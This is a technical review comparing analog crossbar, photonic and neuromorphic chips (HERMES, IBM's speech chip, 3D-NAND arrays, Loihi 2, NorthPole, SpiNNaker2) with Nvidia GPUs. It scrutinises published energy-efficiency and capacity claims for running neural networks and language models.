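Analog chips have run small neural networks almost as accurately as software does, but no programmable one has nearly enough capacity to hold a large language model. IBM has published unusually detailed measurements of three crossbar designs. *A 64-core mixed-signal in-memory compute chip based on phase-change memory* (Le Gallo, Khaddam-Aljameh and colleagues, 2022) reports tests of HERMES, a chip with 64 crossbars, on images and text. *An analog-AI chip for energy-efficient speech recognition and transcription* (Ambrogio, Narayanan and colleagues, 2023) describes a speech model spread over five copies of another chip. *3D-NAND-CIM* (Narayanan, Vasilopoulos and colleagues, 2026) describes crossbars that IBM and the memory maker Micron built out of flash memory, the kind found in solid-state drives.

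| | HERMES | Speech chip | 3D-NAND array |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Sorting small images (CIFAR-10) | Transcribing speech (Librispeech) | Sorting small images (CIFAR-10) |
| Weights in the network | 1.9 million | 45 million, on five chips | 11 million |
| Result on the chip | 92.81% correct | 9.26% of words wrong | 95.96% correct |
| Same network in software | 93.67% correct | 7.45% of words wrong | 96.39% correct |
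| Efficiency | 2.48 or 9.76 TOPS/W | Up to 12.4 TOPS/W | Up to 4.2 TOPS/W |
| What the efficiency covers | Matrix products, whole chip | Best of the five chips, without digital steps | Matrix products, repeated in a loop |

CIFAR-10 is an easy test by current standards, with images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten categories. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred categories, the flash array scored 76.57%, compared with 79.80% in software. The accuracy gap was 3.2 percentage points, up from 0.4 on CIFAR-10.

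### HERMES: accuracy in one mode, efficiency in another

HERMES stores weights in phase-change memory, a material that conducts well when crystalline and poorly when amorphous. A pulse of current leaves each cell somewhere between the two. One pulse rarely produces exactly the right conductance, so the chip reads the cell after each pulse and adjusts the next one, for up to 30 rounds. Each weight has four cells, two for positive values and two for negative ones.

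Le Gallo and colleagues sent 2,048 random inputs to every core and compared the outputs with exact answers. Most of the error came from imprecisely written weights. Although inputs and outputs had 8 bits, the cores were only about as precise as a digital circuit with weights of 3 to 4 bits. A simulation with only the weight errors and the 8-bit rounding came close to the chip's real score on CIFAR-10. On accuracy, this supports Katti and colleagues' view that variation between cells is a bigger problem than the converters.

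The two efficiency figures come from two ways of reading the cells. In the fast mode, the chip handles positive and negative inputs in a single read by reversing the voltage for one of the signs. But phase-change cells don't conduct equally well in both directions, so the result is less accurate. The precise mode always applies the voltage in the same direction and takes four reads, one for each combination of signs, which cuts efficiency from 9.76 to 2.48 TOPS/W. Every accuracy result in the paper comes from the precise mode, so the score of 92.81% corresponds to 2.48 TOPS/W, and quoting it beside 9.76 is misleading.

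Both figures also apply only when all 64 cores are busy with matrix products. Le Gallo and colleagues also measured a more realistic case, an image-captioning network. One step of its main unit used 5.24 microjoules, including the digital processing. The whole network has 4.08 million weights, so a step needs at most 8.2 million operations, and the efficiency can't have been higher than about 1.6 TOPS/W. The energy measurement still leaves out some of the work, because a separate chip on the test board passed values between layers.

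### The speech chip: losses outside the crossbar

The speech chip's efficiency fell quickly as the measurement covered more of the system. A single crossbar tile reached 20 TOPS/W at its peak, the best of the five chips reached 12.4, and the five together reached about 7.1. Ambrogio and colleagues attribute the loss to communication, unused tiles and inefficient digital processing. The fifth chip was the least efficient because it used only 13 of its 34 tiles but still had to move a great deal of data. The whole network ran at about a third of the single tile's peak efficiency, which supports Dally's argument that low-energy multiplication doesn't guarantee a low-energy system.

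The chip has no digital processors, so an ordinary computer did the steps that don't suit a crossbar. Ambrogio and colleagues simulated a digital circuit to estimate how much energy those steps would use in a finished product, which gave 6.9 TOPS/W for the complete system. The digital steps made little difference because there was only one digital operation for every 325 on the chip. A modern language model would need a larger share of digital operations, since attention multiplies values that the model has only just calculated.

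The speech model came from MLPerf, an industry benchmark, and the team loaded its weights without retraining it to tolerate noise. At first the chips got 9.48% of words wrong. Errors in the first layer hurt accuracy most because they carried through every later layer, so the team spread that layer's inputs over more rows of the crossbar. With N rows, the signal grows in proportion to N while independent noise grows only with √N. This lowered the error rate to 9.26%. The chips still made 24% more mistakes than the software version, and their error rate was above the 8.38% that would count as equivalent under MLPerf's rules.

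Ambrogio and colleagues calculate that their system would process 14 times as many speech samples per joule as the best MLPerf entry at the time, a substantial gain on a commercially relevant task. But they simulated part of the system, and the system missed the accuracy limit. After retraining to tolerate noise, a much smaller network that recognizes 12 spoken keywords ran entirely on the chip and met its accuracy limit. It got 86.14% correct, compared with 86.75% in software.

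### Peking University's "478 times faster" chip

News reports in July 2026 credited a Chinese analog chip with a far larger advantage. Chik (2026), in *Chinese team’s brain-mimicking chip ‘up to 478 times faster than Nvidia GPU’*, reports that it runs at 50 to 478 times the speed of Nvidia's A100, a GPU from 2020. Peking University announced the chip under the headline *PKU-led research team develops world’s first chip matching speed of human brain* (2026).

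*A sub–10-millisecond neural dynamical system based on phase-change memristors* (2026) describes a chip that reconstructs the folded surface of the brain's cortex. The program deforms a surface step by step, following an equation that contains a neural network, and adjusts the length of each step to keep the error below a set limit. The chip completes one iteration in 2.12 milliseconds. Because each step depends on the one before, the task is probably poorly suited to GPUs, which get their speed from doing many independent calculations at once.

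The figure of 478 is for speed, not energy. It is the top of the range and comes from a combination of measurements and simulations. The paper also reports 12 to 25 times lower power than other specialized chips for the same kind of problem. The arrays on the chip cover only 0.28 square millimetres, so they hold very little data. The result is good for medical imaging, but it is almost no evidence of how the design would run a language model.

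The chip's most original feature is its use of drift, the slow change in a phase-change cell's conductance after data is written to it. The Peking team controls drift precisely and uses it to set the length of each step in the calculation, whereas IBM's engineers treat it as an error to correct. An analog defect can be useful when designers build the algorithm around it, although this works for one family of equations and not for neural networks in general.

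### Processors that use light

Photonic processors are harder to compare with crossbars. *Metadevices that compute* (Hadia, Tsilipakos and colleagues, 2026) reviews experiments in which devices used light or microwaves to multiply matrices, solve equations and run trained neural networks. The review compares the devices by function rather than by performance on a common task, so it doesn't establish whether any of them would use less energy than HERMES.

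It does explain the mathematics behind the interferometer mesh. Any matrix W can be written as a product of three simpler ones, W = UΣV†. U and V† only redistribute light among the channels, which a mesh of beam splitters and phase shifters can in principle do without losing any light. Σ scales each channel separately. A passive device can dim light but not amplify it, so every scaling factor must lie between zero and one. If a layer's largest factor is 10, the designer has to divide the whole matrix by 10, which reduces the power of the light reaching the detector by a factor of 100.

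Noise obscures a weaker signal more easily. Hadia and colleagues list noise among the main obstacles to practical machines, along with optical loss, limited precision, variation between devices and the overhead of converting signals. Crossbars share most of these problems, but they can store their weights in the device that does the multiplication.

### HERMES against the H100

Katti and colleagues compare HERMES with the best-known neuromorphic chips and with Nvidia's H100. None of the chips in their comparison is photonic.

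| Processor | Process node | Throughput | Power | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loihi 2 | 7 nm | 33.9 TOPS | 2.26 W | 15 TOPS/W |
| SpiNNaker2 | 22 nm | 4.6 TOPS | 0.72 W | 6.4 TOPS/W |
| TrueNorth | 28 nm | 0.026 trillion synaptic operations per second | 0.065 W | 0.4 trillion synaptic operations per second per watt |
| BrainScaleS-2 | 65 nm | 0.052 TOPS | 5.6 W | 0.0093 TOPS/W |
| HERMES, precise mode | 14 nm | 16.1 TOPS | 6.49 W | 2.48 TOPS/W |
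| HERMES, fast mode | 14 nm | 63.1 TOPS | 6.49 W | 9.76 TOPS/W |
| Nvidia H100 | 5 nm | 3,958 TOPS | 700 W | 5.65 TOPS/W |

The H100's entry uses its peak rate of 3,958 TOPS, which Nvidia specifies for 8-bit numbers with "sparsity", a mode in which the chip skips two of every four weights because developers have set them to zero. For an ordinary network, the peak rate is half as high, which gives 2.8 TOPS/W. Compared with that figure, HERMES is about three and a half times as efficient in its fast mode and slightly less efficient in the mode that produced its accuracy results.

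The H100 is made on a much newer process node than HERMES, so some of its efficiency comes from better manufacturing. But it dates from 2022, and Nvidia has since released more efficient GPUs. TrueNorth's figures are not comparable with the rest, because a synaptic operation processes one spike at one connection rather than multiplying two numbers.

The token budget in the previous section is a better comparison for HERMES because it includes reading weights from external memory. At 2.48 TOPS/W, HERMES would use 0.81 millijoules for the two billion operations that a model with a billion weights needs per token. The estimate for a digital chip was 40.4 millijoules at a batch size of one and 0.76 at a batch size of 100. HERMES would therefore use one-fiftieth of the digital chip's energy with a single user, but slightly more energy than the digital chip with a hundred. The other IBM measurements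 give similar results, with 0.48 millijoules for the flash array and 0.29 for the complete speech system.

These values lie between the 0.15 millijoules calculated for a crossbar that needs one read per result and the 1.4 millijoules for one that needs sixteen. Measurements on real chips have so far fallen between the positions of Dally and the defenders of analog hardware.

### Why capacity is the larger problem

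Even the fifty-fold saving depends on the model being too big to fit in a digital chip's own memory. HERMES holds 4.2 million weights. Groq's first chip has 230 megabytes of ordinary on-chip memory, enough for about 55 times as many weights at 8 bits each. A digital chip can therefore run a network that fits on HERMES without reading external memory, which removes the crossbar's main advantage. An analog chip would have to hold many more weights to show that advantage in practice.

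*Physical Foundation Models* (Wright, Wang and colleagues, 2026) puts the largest programmable crossbars at about a million weights per array and fewer than 100 million per chip. Wright and colleagues use this limit to argue for chips with permanently fixed weights, so they have some reason to stress it, but the published chips support their figures. The largest chip in the comparison by Narayanan and colleagues is a 2022 flash chip that held about 80 million weights and detected human poses in video. At fewer than 100 million weights per chip, a model with a trillion weights, roughly the size of today's largest, would need more than 10,000 chips.

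| Chip | Weights per chip | Chips for a trillion weights |
|---|---|---|
| HERMES | 4.2 million | 238,000 |
| IBM speech chip, densest setting | 17.8 million | 56,000 |
| 3D-NAND prototype | 25 million | 40,000 |
| Flash chip from 2022 | 80 million | 12,500 |
| Nvidia H100, 8-bit weights in its external memory | 80 billion | 13 |

Operators can't get around this by loading one part of the model after another onto a few chips. According to Ambrogio and colleagues, writing to non-volatile memory, which keeps its contents without power, is slow, takes a lot of energy and eventually wears out the cells. An analog chip that uses this memory therefore has to store every weight before it starts. Some in-memory designs avoid the problem by using the same fast, rewritable memory as ordinary processors. One fully digital design that Narayanan and colleagues list reaches 62.84 TOPS/W, the highest figure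 in their comparison, but it holds only about 131,000 weights, and the figure leaves out the energy for reloading them.

The flash array is the most promising attempt to raise capacity. Flash makers already stack memory cells in many layers. Narayanan and colleagues bonded such a stack to a separate chip that holds the converters and control circuits, and they report a density of about 5 million weights per square millimetre. Counting only the area of each chip's computing circuits, that is roughly 50 times as dense as HERMES and 75 times as dense as the speech chip. At that density, a chip the size of an H100 could hold about 4 billion weights, so a trillion weights would need about 250 such chips.

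Nobody has built such a chip, and the density figure is an estimate. Narayanan and colleagues divide the number of weights by the 5 square millimetres that the necessary circuits would occupy, rather than by the larger area of the test chip. The memory covers only about a quarter of a square millimetre. Converters, input drivers and control circuits take up most of the area, and the team expects to shrink them, which would increase the density.

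Stacking also slows the array. It can use only one of its 48 layers at a time, so it needs 48 reads of 360 nanoseconds each, or about 17 microseconds, to use all its weights once. Its peak rate is 2.9 TOPS, less than a twentieth of HERMES's peak rate in fast mode. The lower speed may matter less for generating text than for other work, since the layers of a neural network have to run one after another anyway.

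### Noise, drift and variation between cells

A larger analog chip would also have to be accurate enough for a larger model. Karfakis and Gupta (2026), in *Enabling Retraining-Free Accurate Inference in Analog Compute in Memory Accelerators*, trace the errors to three stages. The converter at the input rounds the numbers. The cells then multiply them by weights that are slightly wrong. Finally, the ADC rounds the result and clips any value outside its range.

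The weights are wrong for several reasons. Writing leaves an error that stays until the next write, while read noise changes from one moment to the next. Drift adds an error that grows with time. In phase-change memory, conductance falls according to

G(t) = G(t₀) · (t/t₀)^(−ν)

where G(t₀) is the conductance at an initial time t₀ and ν is a small number that differs from cell to cell. Suppose that one cell has ν = 0.05 and another 0.06, values chosen for illustration. Between one second and one day after writing, the first falls to 57% of its initial conductance and the second to 51%. The chip can multiply all its outputs by a common factor to make up for the average loss, but the two cells will still differ by about 12% relative to each other. No common factor can remove that difference.

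Drift slows over time, which makes it more manageable than it looks from these numbers. In the same example, the first cell loses only another 9% between the end of the first day and the end of the first week. Consistent with this, the speech chips' error rate rose only from 9.48% to 9.89% after more than a week without recalibration.

Engineers can also prepare the network for these errors through hardware-aware training. They add simulated noise during training so that the network learns weights that still work when they are slightly off. HERMES's networks were trained this way, including the one that scored 92.81%. The method is expensive for a language model because it requires repeating part of the training.

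### Language models under analog noise

Researchers have tested large language models on analog hardware almost entirely in simulation, since no analog chip can hold one. The language models that have run on real analog chips are much smaller. Le Gallo and colleagues used the HERMES chip to run a network of 1.3 million weights that predicts the next character in a text. The software version needed 1.336 bits per character, and the chip needed less than 0.1 bits more. In 2025 Chen, Ambrogio and colleagues at IBM ran ALBERT, a compact language model with the same basic design as today's large ones, on a 14-nanometre analog chip.

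IBM's *Analog Foundation Models* (2025), by Büchel and colleagues, applied hardware-aware training to two larger models, using billions of tokens of text. Karfakis and Gupta compare the published results with their own simulations at the same noise level. Microsoft's Phi-3-mini averaged 72.9% on a set of benchmarks without retraining and 79.7% with it. The smaller model, Meta's Llama-3.2-1B, improved from 36.4% to 45.5%.

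Karfakis and Gupta wanted to avoid the retraining. Their method uses the fact that the same calculation can take many forms, some of which suffer less from analog errors. A few unusually large values cause much of the error, because the converter's range has to cover them, which leaves few levels for the other values. A mathematical rotation spreads the large values out. For example, it can turn the four numbers 8, 0, 0, 0 into four numbers that each have size 4, so the converter's range can be half as wide and its steps half as large.

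If R is the rotation and Rᵀ its inverse, then

W·x = Rᵀ · (R·W) · x

The crossbar stores R·W instead of W, and a digital circuit applies Rᵀ to the output, so a perfect chip would give exactly the same answer as it would with W. Karfakis and Gupta rotate the inputs in a similar way and subtract their average beforehand. In their simulations, these steps add less than 1% to the number of operations.

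The new method helps most where accuracy has fallen furthest. With 6-bit ADCs and resistive memory simulated at one day after the weights were written, Microsoft's 14-billion-weight Phi-4 fell from 74.4% to 27.0% on four benchmarks, barely better than guessing. The method brought it back to 72.2%. On the two models that IBM had retrained, the method came close to IBM's results, with 78.4% for Phi-3-mini and 42.8% for Llama-3.2-1B. Small models generally recovered less than large ones, which is a problem for analog hardware because it will be able to hold small models first.

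These simulations assume far more hardware than exists. Phi-4 would fill nearly 800 of IBM's speech chips at their densest setting. The simulated crossbars handle only the fixed weights, while attention and the first and last layers stay digital. Karfakis and Gupta leave the effect on a whole system's speed and energy to later work.

The key-value cache is harder to store in a crossbar, because it grows with every token and the chip would have to keep writing new cells. Ambrogio and colleagues regard frequent writing as impractical, but Feng, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue in *Selective KV Cache Protection for Noise-Resilient LLM Inference* that newer memory devices make it feasible with reasonable energy use. The potential savings are considerable, since reading the cache can take more energy than anything else when a chip serves many users.

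Feng and colleagues simulated an analog cache for nine language models and measured perplexity, which falls as a model gets better at predicting text. Noise raised the average perplexity from 11.06 to 33.91. Most of the increase came from two small models, Qwen3-0.6B and Llama-3.2-1B, whose perplexity rose more than sixfold. The average for the other seven rose from 10.2 to 17.6.

Most of the damage came from errors in a few tokens. Language models tend to put spare attention on the first token, so an error there affects everything that follows, and the most recent tokens matter because they carry the immediate context. Feng and colleagues therefore kept the first 8 tokens and the latest 120 in digital memory and left the rest of the 8,000-token cache in the crossbar. Average perplexity fell to 11.95, close to the noise-free value.

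Feng and colleagues fitted their noise model to measurements from hundreds of real chips, which makes it more credible than a purely theoretical one, but they didn't run the language models on those chips. In a harsher test that simulated a chip at 100°C, protecting the selected tokens raised Qwen3-8B's score on school mathematics problems from 42.7% to 80.2%. They estimate that the protection would add 3% to the energy used in generation. This estimate is based on a design and is relative to an unprotected analog cache, not a GPU.

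## Side-by-side tests of neuromorphic chips and GPUs

Digital neuromorphic chips have progressed further with language models than analog ones. Intel's Loihi 2 and IBM's NorthPole have both run models with hundreds of millions of weights or more, and their developers have published comparisons of their energy use with that of Nvidia GPUs. The reported energy advantages in generating text range from about 2-fold to more than 70-fold, and a small robotics task on another chip showed an advantage of more than 10,000-fold. Much of this spread comes from differences in how the GPUs were tested.

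### A language model on Loihi 2

Abreu and colleagues, some of whom work at Intel, put a language model with 370 million weights on Loihi 2 in early 2025. They chose an unusual "MatMul-free" design that suits the chip. Every weight in the model's large matrices is −c, 0 or +c, where c is a fixed scaling factor, so the hardware can add and subtract where an ordinary network would multiply. The model also has a fixed-size summary of the text so far instead of attention and a key-value cache, so the energy per token stays the same however long the text gets.

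The team also ran the same model on an H100. They collected figures for transformers, the design behind today's large language models, on the H100 and on a Jetson Orin Nano. The Jetson is an Nvidia module for robots and other small devices that draws at most 15 watts. All the tests used a batch size of one, and the generation figures below are for sequences of 500 tokens.

| | Loihi 2, MatMul-free model | H100, same model | H100, transformer of the same size | Jetson, Qwen2 (500 million weights) |
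|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens generated per second | 41.5 | 13.4 | 22.4 | 13.4 |
| Millijoules per generated token | 405 | 10,100 | 5,500 | 791 |
| Millijoules per prompt token, 500-token prompt | 3.7 | 6.1 | 11.3 | 17.9 |
| Millijoules per prompt token, 16,000-token prompt | 3.7 | 0.9 | 3.8 | 5.3 |
| Average score on six language tests | 39.8 | 39.6 | 41.1 | 51.1 |

Loihi 2 used a twenty-fifth as much energy as the H100 to generate text with the same model. During prefill, the H100's energy per token fell as prompts got longer. It matched Loihi 2's somewhere between 1,000 and 4,000 tokens and was a quarter of Loihi 2's at 16,000.

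### Why the H100 did so badly

In this test the H100, a 700-watt data-center GPU, generated text no faster than a 15-watt module. *More than MACs* (Olin-Ammentorp, 2025) gives the H100's memory bandwidth as up to 3.3 terabytes per second. The model fills 0.74 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight, so memory speed alone would allow about 4,500 tokens per second. The H100 produced 13 while drawing only about 135 watts. The bottleneck was most likely the software launching a long series of very small operations, and evidently not memory or arithmetic.

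IBM's test of NorthPole suggests that the 25-fold gap has more to do with the GPU's software than with Loihi 2. *Breakthrough low-latency, high-energy-efficiency LLM inference performance using NorthPole* (Appuswamy, Debole and colleagues, 2024) includes a test of a model with 3 billion weights on an H100, using software tuned for language models. With a single user, the H100 generated 406 tokens per second. That is 30 times as fast as in the Loihi 2 study, even though IBM's model was eight times as large. Even at the H100's full rated power, it comes to 1.7 joules per token. If energy shrank in proportion to the model, 370 million weights would take about 0.2 joules, half of what Loihi 2 used. This estimate favors the GPU, since fixed overheads matter more for small models and IBM's test used 4-bit weights.

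The choice of network also put the GPU at a disadvantage. On the H100, the MatMul-free model used nearly twice as much energy per token as a transformer of the same size. *SymbolicLight V1* (2026) reports a similar penalty for a spiking language model with 194 million weights. On an older Nvidia card, that model used about 2.8 joules per token, compared with 0.9 for GPT-2, a conventional model of nearly the same size. Those figures are rough because the test read the card's power only once after each run. Still, running the same network on both machines is a fair test only if a GPU user would choose that network.

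The batch size of one also put the GPU at a disadvantage. Olin-Ammentorp plots benchmark results for 12 language models on Nvidia's H100 and B200, and the energy per token falls as the batch grows.

### The closer comparison with the Jetson

The Jetson is a more suitable comparison because it serves the same purpose as a small neuromorphic system. Loihi 2 used about half as much energy per generated token as the Jetson. The Loihi 2 chips together drew more power, about 17 watts compared with about 11, but they generated tokens three times as fast.

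However, the Jetson was running a much better model. Guessing would score about 33 on these six tests, so Qwen2 scored 18 points above chance and the MatMul-free model only 6. Qwen2 has 35% more weights, but that is unlikely to explain the gap. Abreu and colleagues expect better training to bring the MatMul-free design to a similar level. Until someone does that training, the comparison shows only that the worse model used half the energy.

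The GPUs also used 16-bit numbers throughout, while the Loihi 2 version used 8-bit weights. Abreu and colleagues imitated Loihi 2's number formats on a GPU and found that converting the model to them didn't lower its score. Qwen2 might tolerate 8-bit weights equally well, and using them would halve the data that the Jetson has to read for each token. That change alone could remove much of a two-fold advantage.

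The Loihi 2 figure also leaves out the model's first layer, which turns each token into a list of numbers, and its last layer, which turns numbers back into one of 32,000 possible tokens. Neither layer ran on the chips, while the GPUs ran complete models.

### From one chip to 24

Abreu and colleagues reached their figures in two stages. The model consists of 24 similar blocks, and each block fills one chip. They first ran a single block on a single chip and calculated what 24 would need. When a model generates text, only one block works at a time, because each needs the output of the one before. The estimate therefore added the working power of one chip to the idle power of all 24:

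P = P_active + 24 · P_idle

Multiplying this power by the time for one token gave an estimate of 59 millijoules per token. When the researchers ran all 24 blocks on 24 chips, they measured 405 millijoules, almost seven times as much. Speed was 41.5 tokens per second rather than the estimated 71.3, partly because of communication between chips, and power was about four times the estimate. The gap was smaller for prefill, which used 3.7 millijoules per token rather than the estimated 2.8.

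If the estimate had been right, Loihi 2 would have used about a thirteenth of the Jetson's energy. When measured, it used about half. The team expects further optimization to bring the 24-chip system close to the original estimate of 59 millijoules. In *Event-Driven Language Models with Sparse Neural Activity for Neuromorphic Hardware*, Richter, Lin and colleagues (2026) still start from 405 millijoules and project 75 for a sparser version of the model, which they have not run on the chips.

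Measurements also showed that when Loihi 2 served one user, a generated token used 109 times as much energy as a prompt token. During prefill, the blocks process different tokens at the same time, so all the chips are busy. During generation, 23 of the 24 chips sit idle at any moment but still draw power. A GPU with a batch of one has a similar weakness. Serving many users at once could help Loihi 2 too, if each core had room for every user's state.

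Richter and colleagues also found that in the original version of the model, only about 10% of the values entering the large matrix products were zero. Skipping zeros therefore can't have contributed much to the result. That leaves mainly local memory and very simple weights as the explanation, and NorthPole relies on both.

### How many chips a larger model would need

The 370-million-weight model takes 24 chips without its output layer, and Abreu and colleagues found in early tests that the output layer would take seven more. At 31 chips for the complete model, a model with a trillion weights would need about 84,000 chips. Intel's 1,152-chip Hala Point could hold only about 14 billion weights at that density, less than a fifth of the 8-bit weights that fit in one H100's external memory.

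In *SpikeToken*, Diez and Ghawaly (2026) built a spiking network that splits text into tokens and tested it in simulators for Loihi 2 and SpiNNaker2. They describe current neuromorphic hardware as "insufficient for practical-scale language modeling" and call their own work forward-looking.

### NorthPole's 72.7-fold advantage

IBM's NorthPole can hold considerably more. Each chip has 192 megabytes of memory spread among its 256 cores, plus 32 megabytes for staging inputs and outputs. Appuswamy and colleagues at IBM put 16 NorthPole cards in one server and ran their 3-billion-weight model on them. Each of the model's 14 main layers had its own card, and the output layer took two. Together the cards generated 28,356 tokens per second while using 672 watts, and each user received a new token about every millisecond.

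The paper's main claim is that NorthPole produces 72.7 times as many tokens per joule as a GPU. This compares NorthPole serving 28 users with an H100 serving one, the setting in which the H100 replies fastest. NorthPole's advantage is much smaller in the paper's results for GPUs serving more users. The energy figures below are calculated from the paper's throughput and power figures.

| Hardware | Users served together | Milliseconds per token | Millijoules per token, cards only | NorthPole's advantage |
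|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 NorthPole cards | 28 | 0.99 | 24 | – |
| Nvidia H100 | 1 | 2.46 | 1,720 | 73-fold |
| Nvidia H100 | 16 | 4.78 | 209 | 8.8-fold |
| Nvidia A100 | 64 | 20.1 | 125 | 5.3-fold |
| Nvidia L4 | 64 | 46.3 | 52 | 2.2-fold |

IBM chose the single-user H100 because it holds that NorthPole should be compared with a GPU of similar speed, and no GPU in the test was faster. This comparison is fair for a customer who needs a token every two or three milliseconds. The 8.8-fold figure is more relevant to a customer who is content with one every five milliseconds, and for many chat services even one every 20 milliseconds is fast enough.

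With one user on each side, NorthPole's energy advantage would be about 2.6-fold if both systems drew full power throughout. The 16 cards and the H100 have nearly the same full power, 672 and 700 watts, so their energy per token would depend almost entirely on how long a token takes. This is a rough estimate, because idle NorthPole cards would draw less than full power and a lightly loaded H100 might too. It suggests that most of the 72.7-fold advantage comes from NorthPole serving 28 users while the H100 served one.

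Two other differences favoured NorthPole. First, it used 4-bit numbers for both the weights and the values passed between layers, while the GPUs used 4-bit weights but 16-bit values, because IBM knew of no GPU software that used 4 bits for both. IBM says NorthPole's memory bandwidth matters more than its lower precision, but it didn't test the two separately. Second, IBM measured the power of NorthPole's cards but assumed a constant 700 watts for the H100, because it had no way to measure the GPUs' power at each batch size. The paper acknowledges that this may understate the GPUs' efficiency. The H100 in the Loihi 2 study drew far less than 700 watts, though it was doing far less work.

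The GPUs had the advantage of a newer manufacturing process (4 nanometres for Nvidia's H100, against 12 for IBM's NorthPole), so a modern version of NorthPole should do better. The model run on NorthPole was almost as accurate as the 16-bit original, scoring 0.292 on a programming test against 0.300.

Other work has since repeated the headline number without these conditions. Kashif, Hameed and Iqbal (2026) use it in *Governance at the Edge of Architecture* as evidence that rules based on counting operations miss neuromorphic hardware. Their table lists the H100 at batch 1 beside NorthPole at batch 28, with no note on the difference.

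### A full rack of NorthPole

IBM has since built a larger system and measured the power of whole servers. In *A Scalable NorthPole System with End-to-End Vertical Integration*, DeBole, Appuswamy and colleagues (2025) describe a rack of 288 cards in 18 servers. They ran Granite-3.3, an IBM model with 8 billion weights, on 84 of the cards in six servers. The system served 28 users at a total of 10,341 tokens per second, with 2.8 milliseconds between each user's tokens, and the six servers drew 10 kilowatts. That is about 0.97 joules per token, 40 times the card-only figure for the smaller model.

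Part of the increase comes from including more of the system in the measurement. IBM budgets 50 watts per card, so the 84 cards would account for about 4.2 of the 10 kilowatts. The rest goes to the host processors, fans and power supply losses. A server of this type draws 615 watts before its cards do any work.

Most of the increase comes instead from idle cards. The 3-billion-weight model forms a chain of 15 steps, and IBM sent 14 pairs of requests along it, so nearly every card was busy. The 8-billion-weight model forms a chain of 81 steps, but the cards must also store every user's key-value cache, which leaves room for only 28 users. Since each user's request can occupy just one step at a time, about two-thirds of the steps must be idle at any moment. The larger model needs five times as many cards as the smaller one and produces about a third as many tokens.

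Longer texts make this worse. The 28 users each had a context of 2,048 tokens. With 4,096 tokens each, only 14 users fit, and output fell to 5,098 tokens per second. If the servers still drew 10 kilowatts, each token would take about 2 joules. Either way, the cards hold about 57,000 tokens of context in total, so a single user with a 128,000-token context would need more cards than the model itself does.

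DeBole and colleagues give no GPU figures for the same model. Scaling the H100's result at 16 users by the number of weights gives about 0.56 joules per token for the GPU alone, and its server would add to that. By this crude estimate, NorthPole may have little or no energy advantage over a shared GPU when the whole server is included, although it would still reply several times faster. Settling the question would require measuring both systems with the same parts of the server included.

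The system does show that a real service can run at good accuracy with all of the model's weights held on the chips. The model averaged 56.8 on 19 benchmarks, against 56.4 for the 16-bit original. To reach that accuracy, IBM had to retrain it for low precision, which took up to two weeks on eight H100s. At their rated power, those GPUs would use about as much energy in two weeks as the six NorthPole servers use in eight days.

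NorthPole has much more capacity than Loihi 2 but far less than a GPU. DeBole and colleagues calculate that OpenAI's open model with 120 billion weights would need 440 cards in 28 servers. At the same ratio, a trillion weights would need about 3,700 cards. IBM recommends the system for business tasks that models with fewer than 10 billion weights can handle.

### When the boundary decides the result

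The largest reported advantage comes from a very small network. In *A Spiking Sequence Generator for Polar Trajectories on Neuromorphic Hardware*, Nourse and Quinn (2026) designed a spiking network that traces closed curves, which could drive a robot's legs through repeated strides. Its neurons form a ring in which only one is active at a time. The active neuron silences the others until a helper group passes the activity to its neighbour. Nourse and Quinn ran networks with 4 to 512 ring neurons on a single SpiNNaker2 chip, a desktop processor and an Nvidia RTX 4070.

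For 150 steps, SpiNNaker2 used 0.3 to 0.8 millijoules, the desktop processor 2.1 to 2.6 joules and the GPU 15 to 18 joules. The GPU therefore used roughly 20,000 times as much energy as SpiNNaker2, or more. These figures leave out the energy for loading the network onto the chip and reading back the results. SpiNNaker2 used 10 to 100 times as much energy for loading and readout as the processor and the GPU did, and in such short runs this exceeded the energy it used for the calculation.

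Nourse and Quinn argue that interfacing would matter little in a robot that loads its network once and then runs for a long time. This is plausible, but they could not demonstrate it because SpiNNaker2's software did not yet let this type of network respond continuously to new input. They had to store all the input spikes in advance, and memory limited them to 35 ring neurons for a run of 5,000 steps, which would last well under a second.

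The energy figure for the calculation also rests partly on an assumption. Nourse and Quinn recorded the total energy of a session, including loading and unloading, and multiplied it by the share of time the chip spent running the network. If the chip draws more power while calculating than while loading, the true figure is higher.

The GPU took 2.4 milliseconds per step whether the network had 4 neurons or 512, so almost all of its time and energy must have gone to fixed overhead. Nourse and Quinn acknowledge that they didn't optimize the code for the GPU, but they expect the neuromorphic chip's advantage to survive optimization. Some of it surely would, because a GPU is a very wasteful way to simulate a few hundred neurons.

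The result can reverse with a large network. In 2018 James Knight and Thomas Nowotny found that GPUs simulated a densely connected model of the cortex faster and with less energy than neuromorphic hardware, even though several neuromorphic machines were built to simulate the brain. Yousefzadeh (2025), in *From RISC-V Cores to Neuromorphic Arrays*, cites several other cases in which ordinary processors or GPUs outperformed specialized chips, including neuromorphic ones. Yousefzadeh, who helped design the neuromorphic chip SENECA, attributes these results to flexibility, because programmers can keep improving the software on a general-purpose chip, while a specialized one may be unable to use the improvements.

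### Where the advantage is firm

The case for neuromorphic chips is strongest when the input is sparse. An event camera sends a signal only when a pixel's brightness changes, whereas an ordinary camera sends every pixel of every frame. An event-driven chip that processes the event camera's signals therefore does almost no work while the scene is still. Similarly, a device that waits for a spoken keyword picks up mostly silence or irrelevant noise. Xu and colleagues conclude from their survey that neuromorphic energy savings are most robust in always-on sensing and in tasks whose data naturally contains sparse events.

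Such tasks also avoid the problems that weaken the language-model results. The networks are small enough to fit on one chip, so no chips sit idle in a long chain. With only one user, a GPU can't spread its overhead over a batch. The device runs for months after its designers load the network, which makes the loading energy negligible. The same reasoning applies to small control tasks like the one on SpiNNaker2, once the chip can run them continuously.

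Published tests on small tasks often show very large advantages for neuromorphic chips over GPUs. Abreu and colleagues say that Loihi 2 has shown advantages of orders of magnitude in signal processing. Kashif and colleagues cite a result in which Loihi 2 used about 0.0025 millijoules to recognize a handwritten digit, while GPUs of similar accuracy used 10 to 30 millijoules, at least 4,000 times as much. These results are convincing evidence that neuromorphic chips do better on such tasks, but the size of the advantage is little help in choosing hardware, because buyers would not consider a large GPU for recognizing digits in a small device such as a doorbell.

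In a small device, a neuromorphic chip competes with cheap low-power processors rather than GPUs. Nourse and Quinn concede that neuromorphic versions of standard control methods add little, because modern low-power processors already run those methods quickly and efficiently. They therefore look for networks whose behavior over time is hard to reproduce with ordinary control software. A ratio measured against a low-power processor would be more useful than one measured against a GPU, though smaller.

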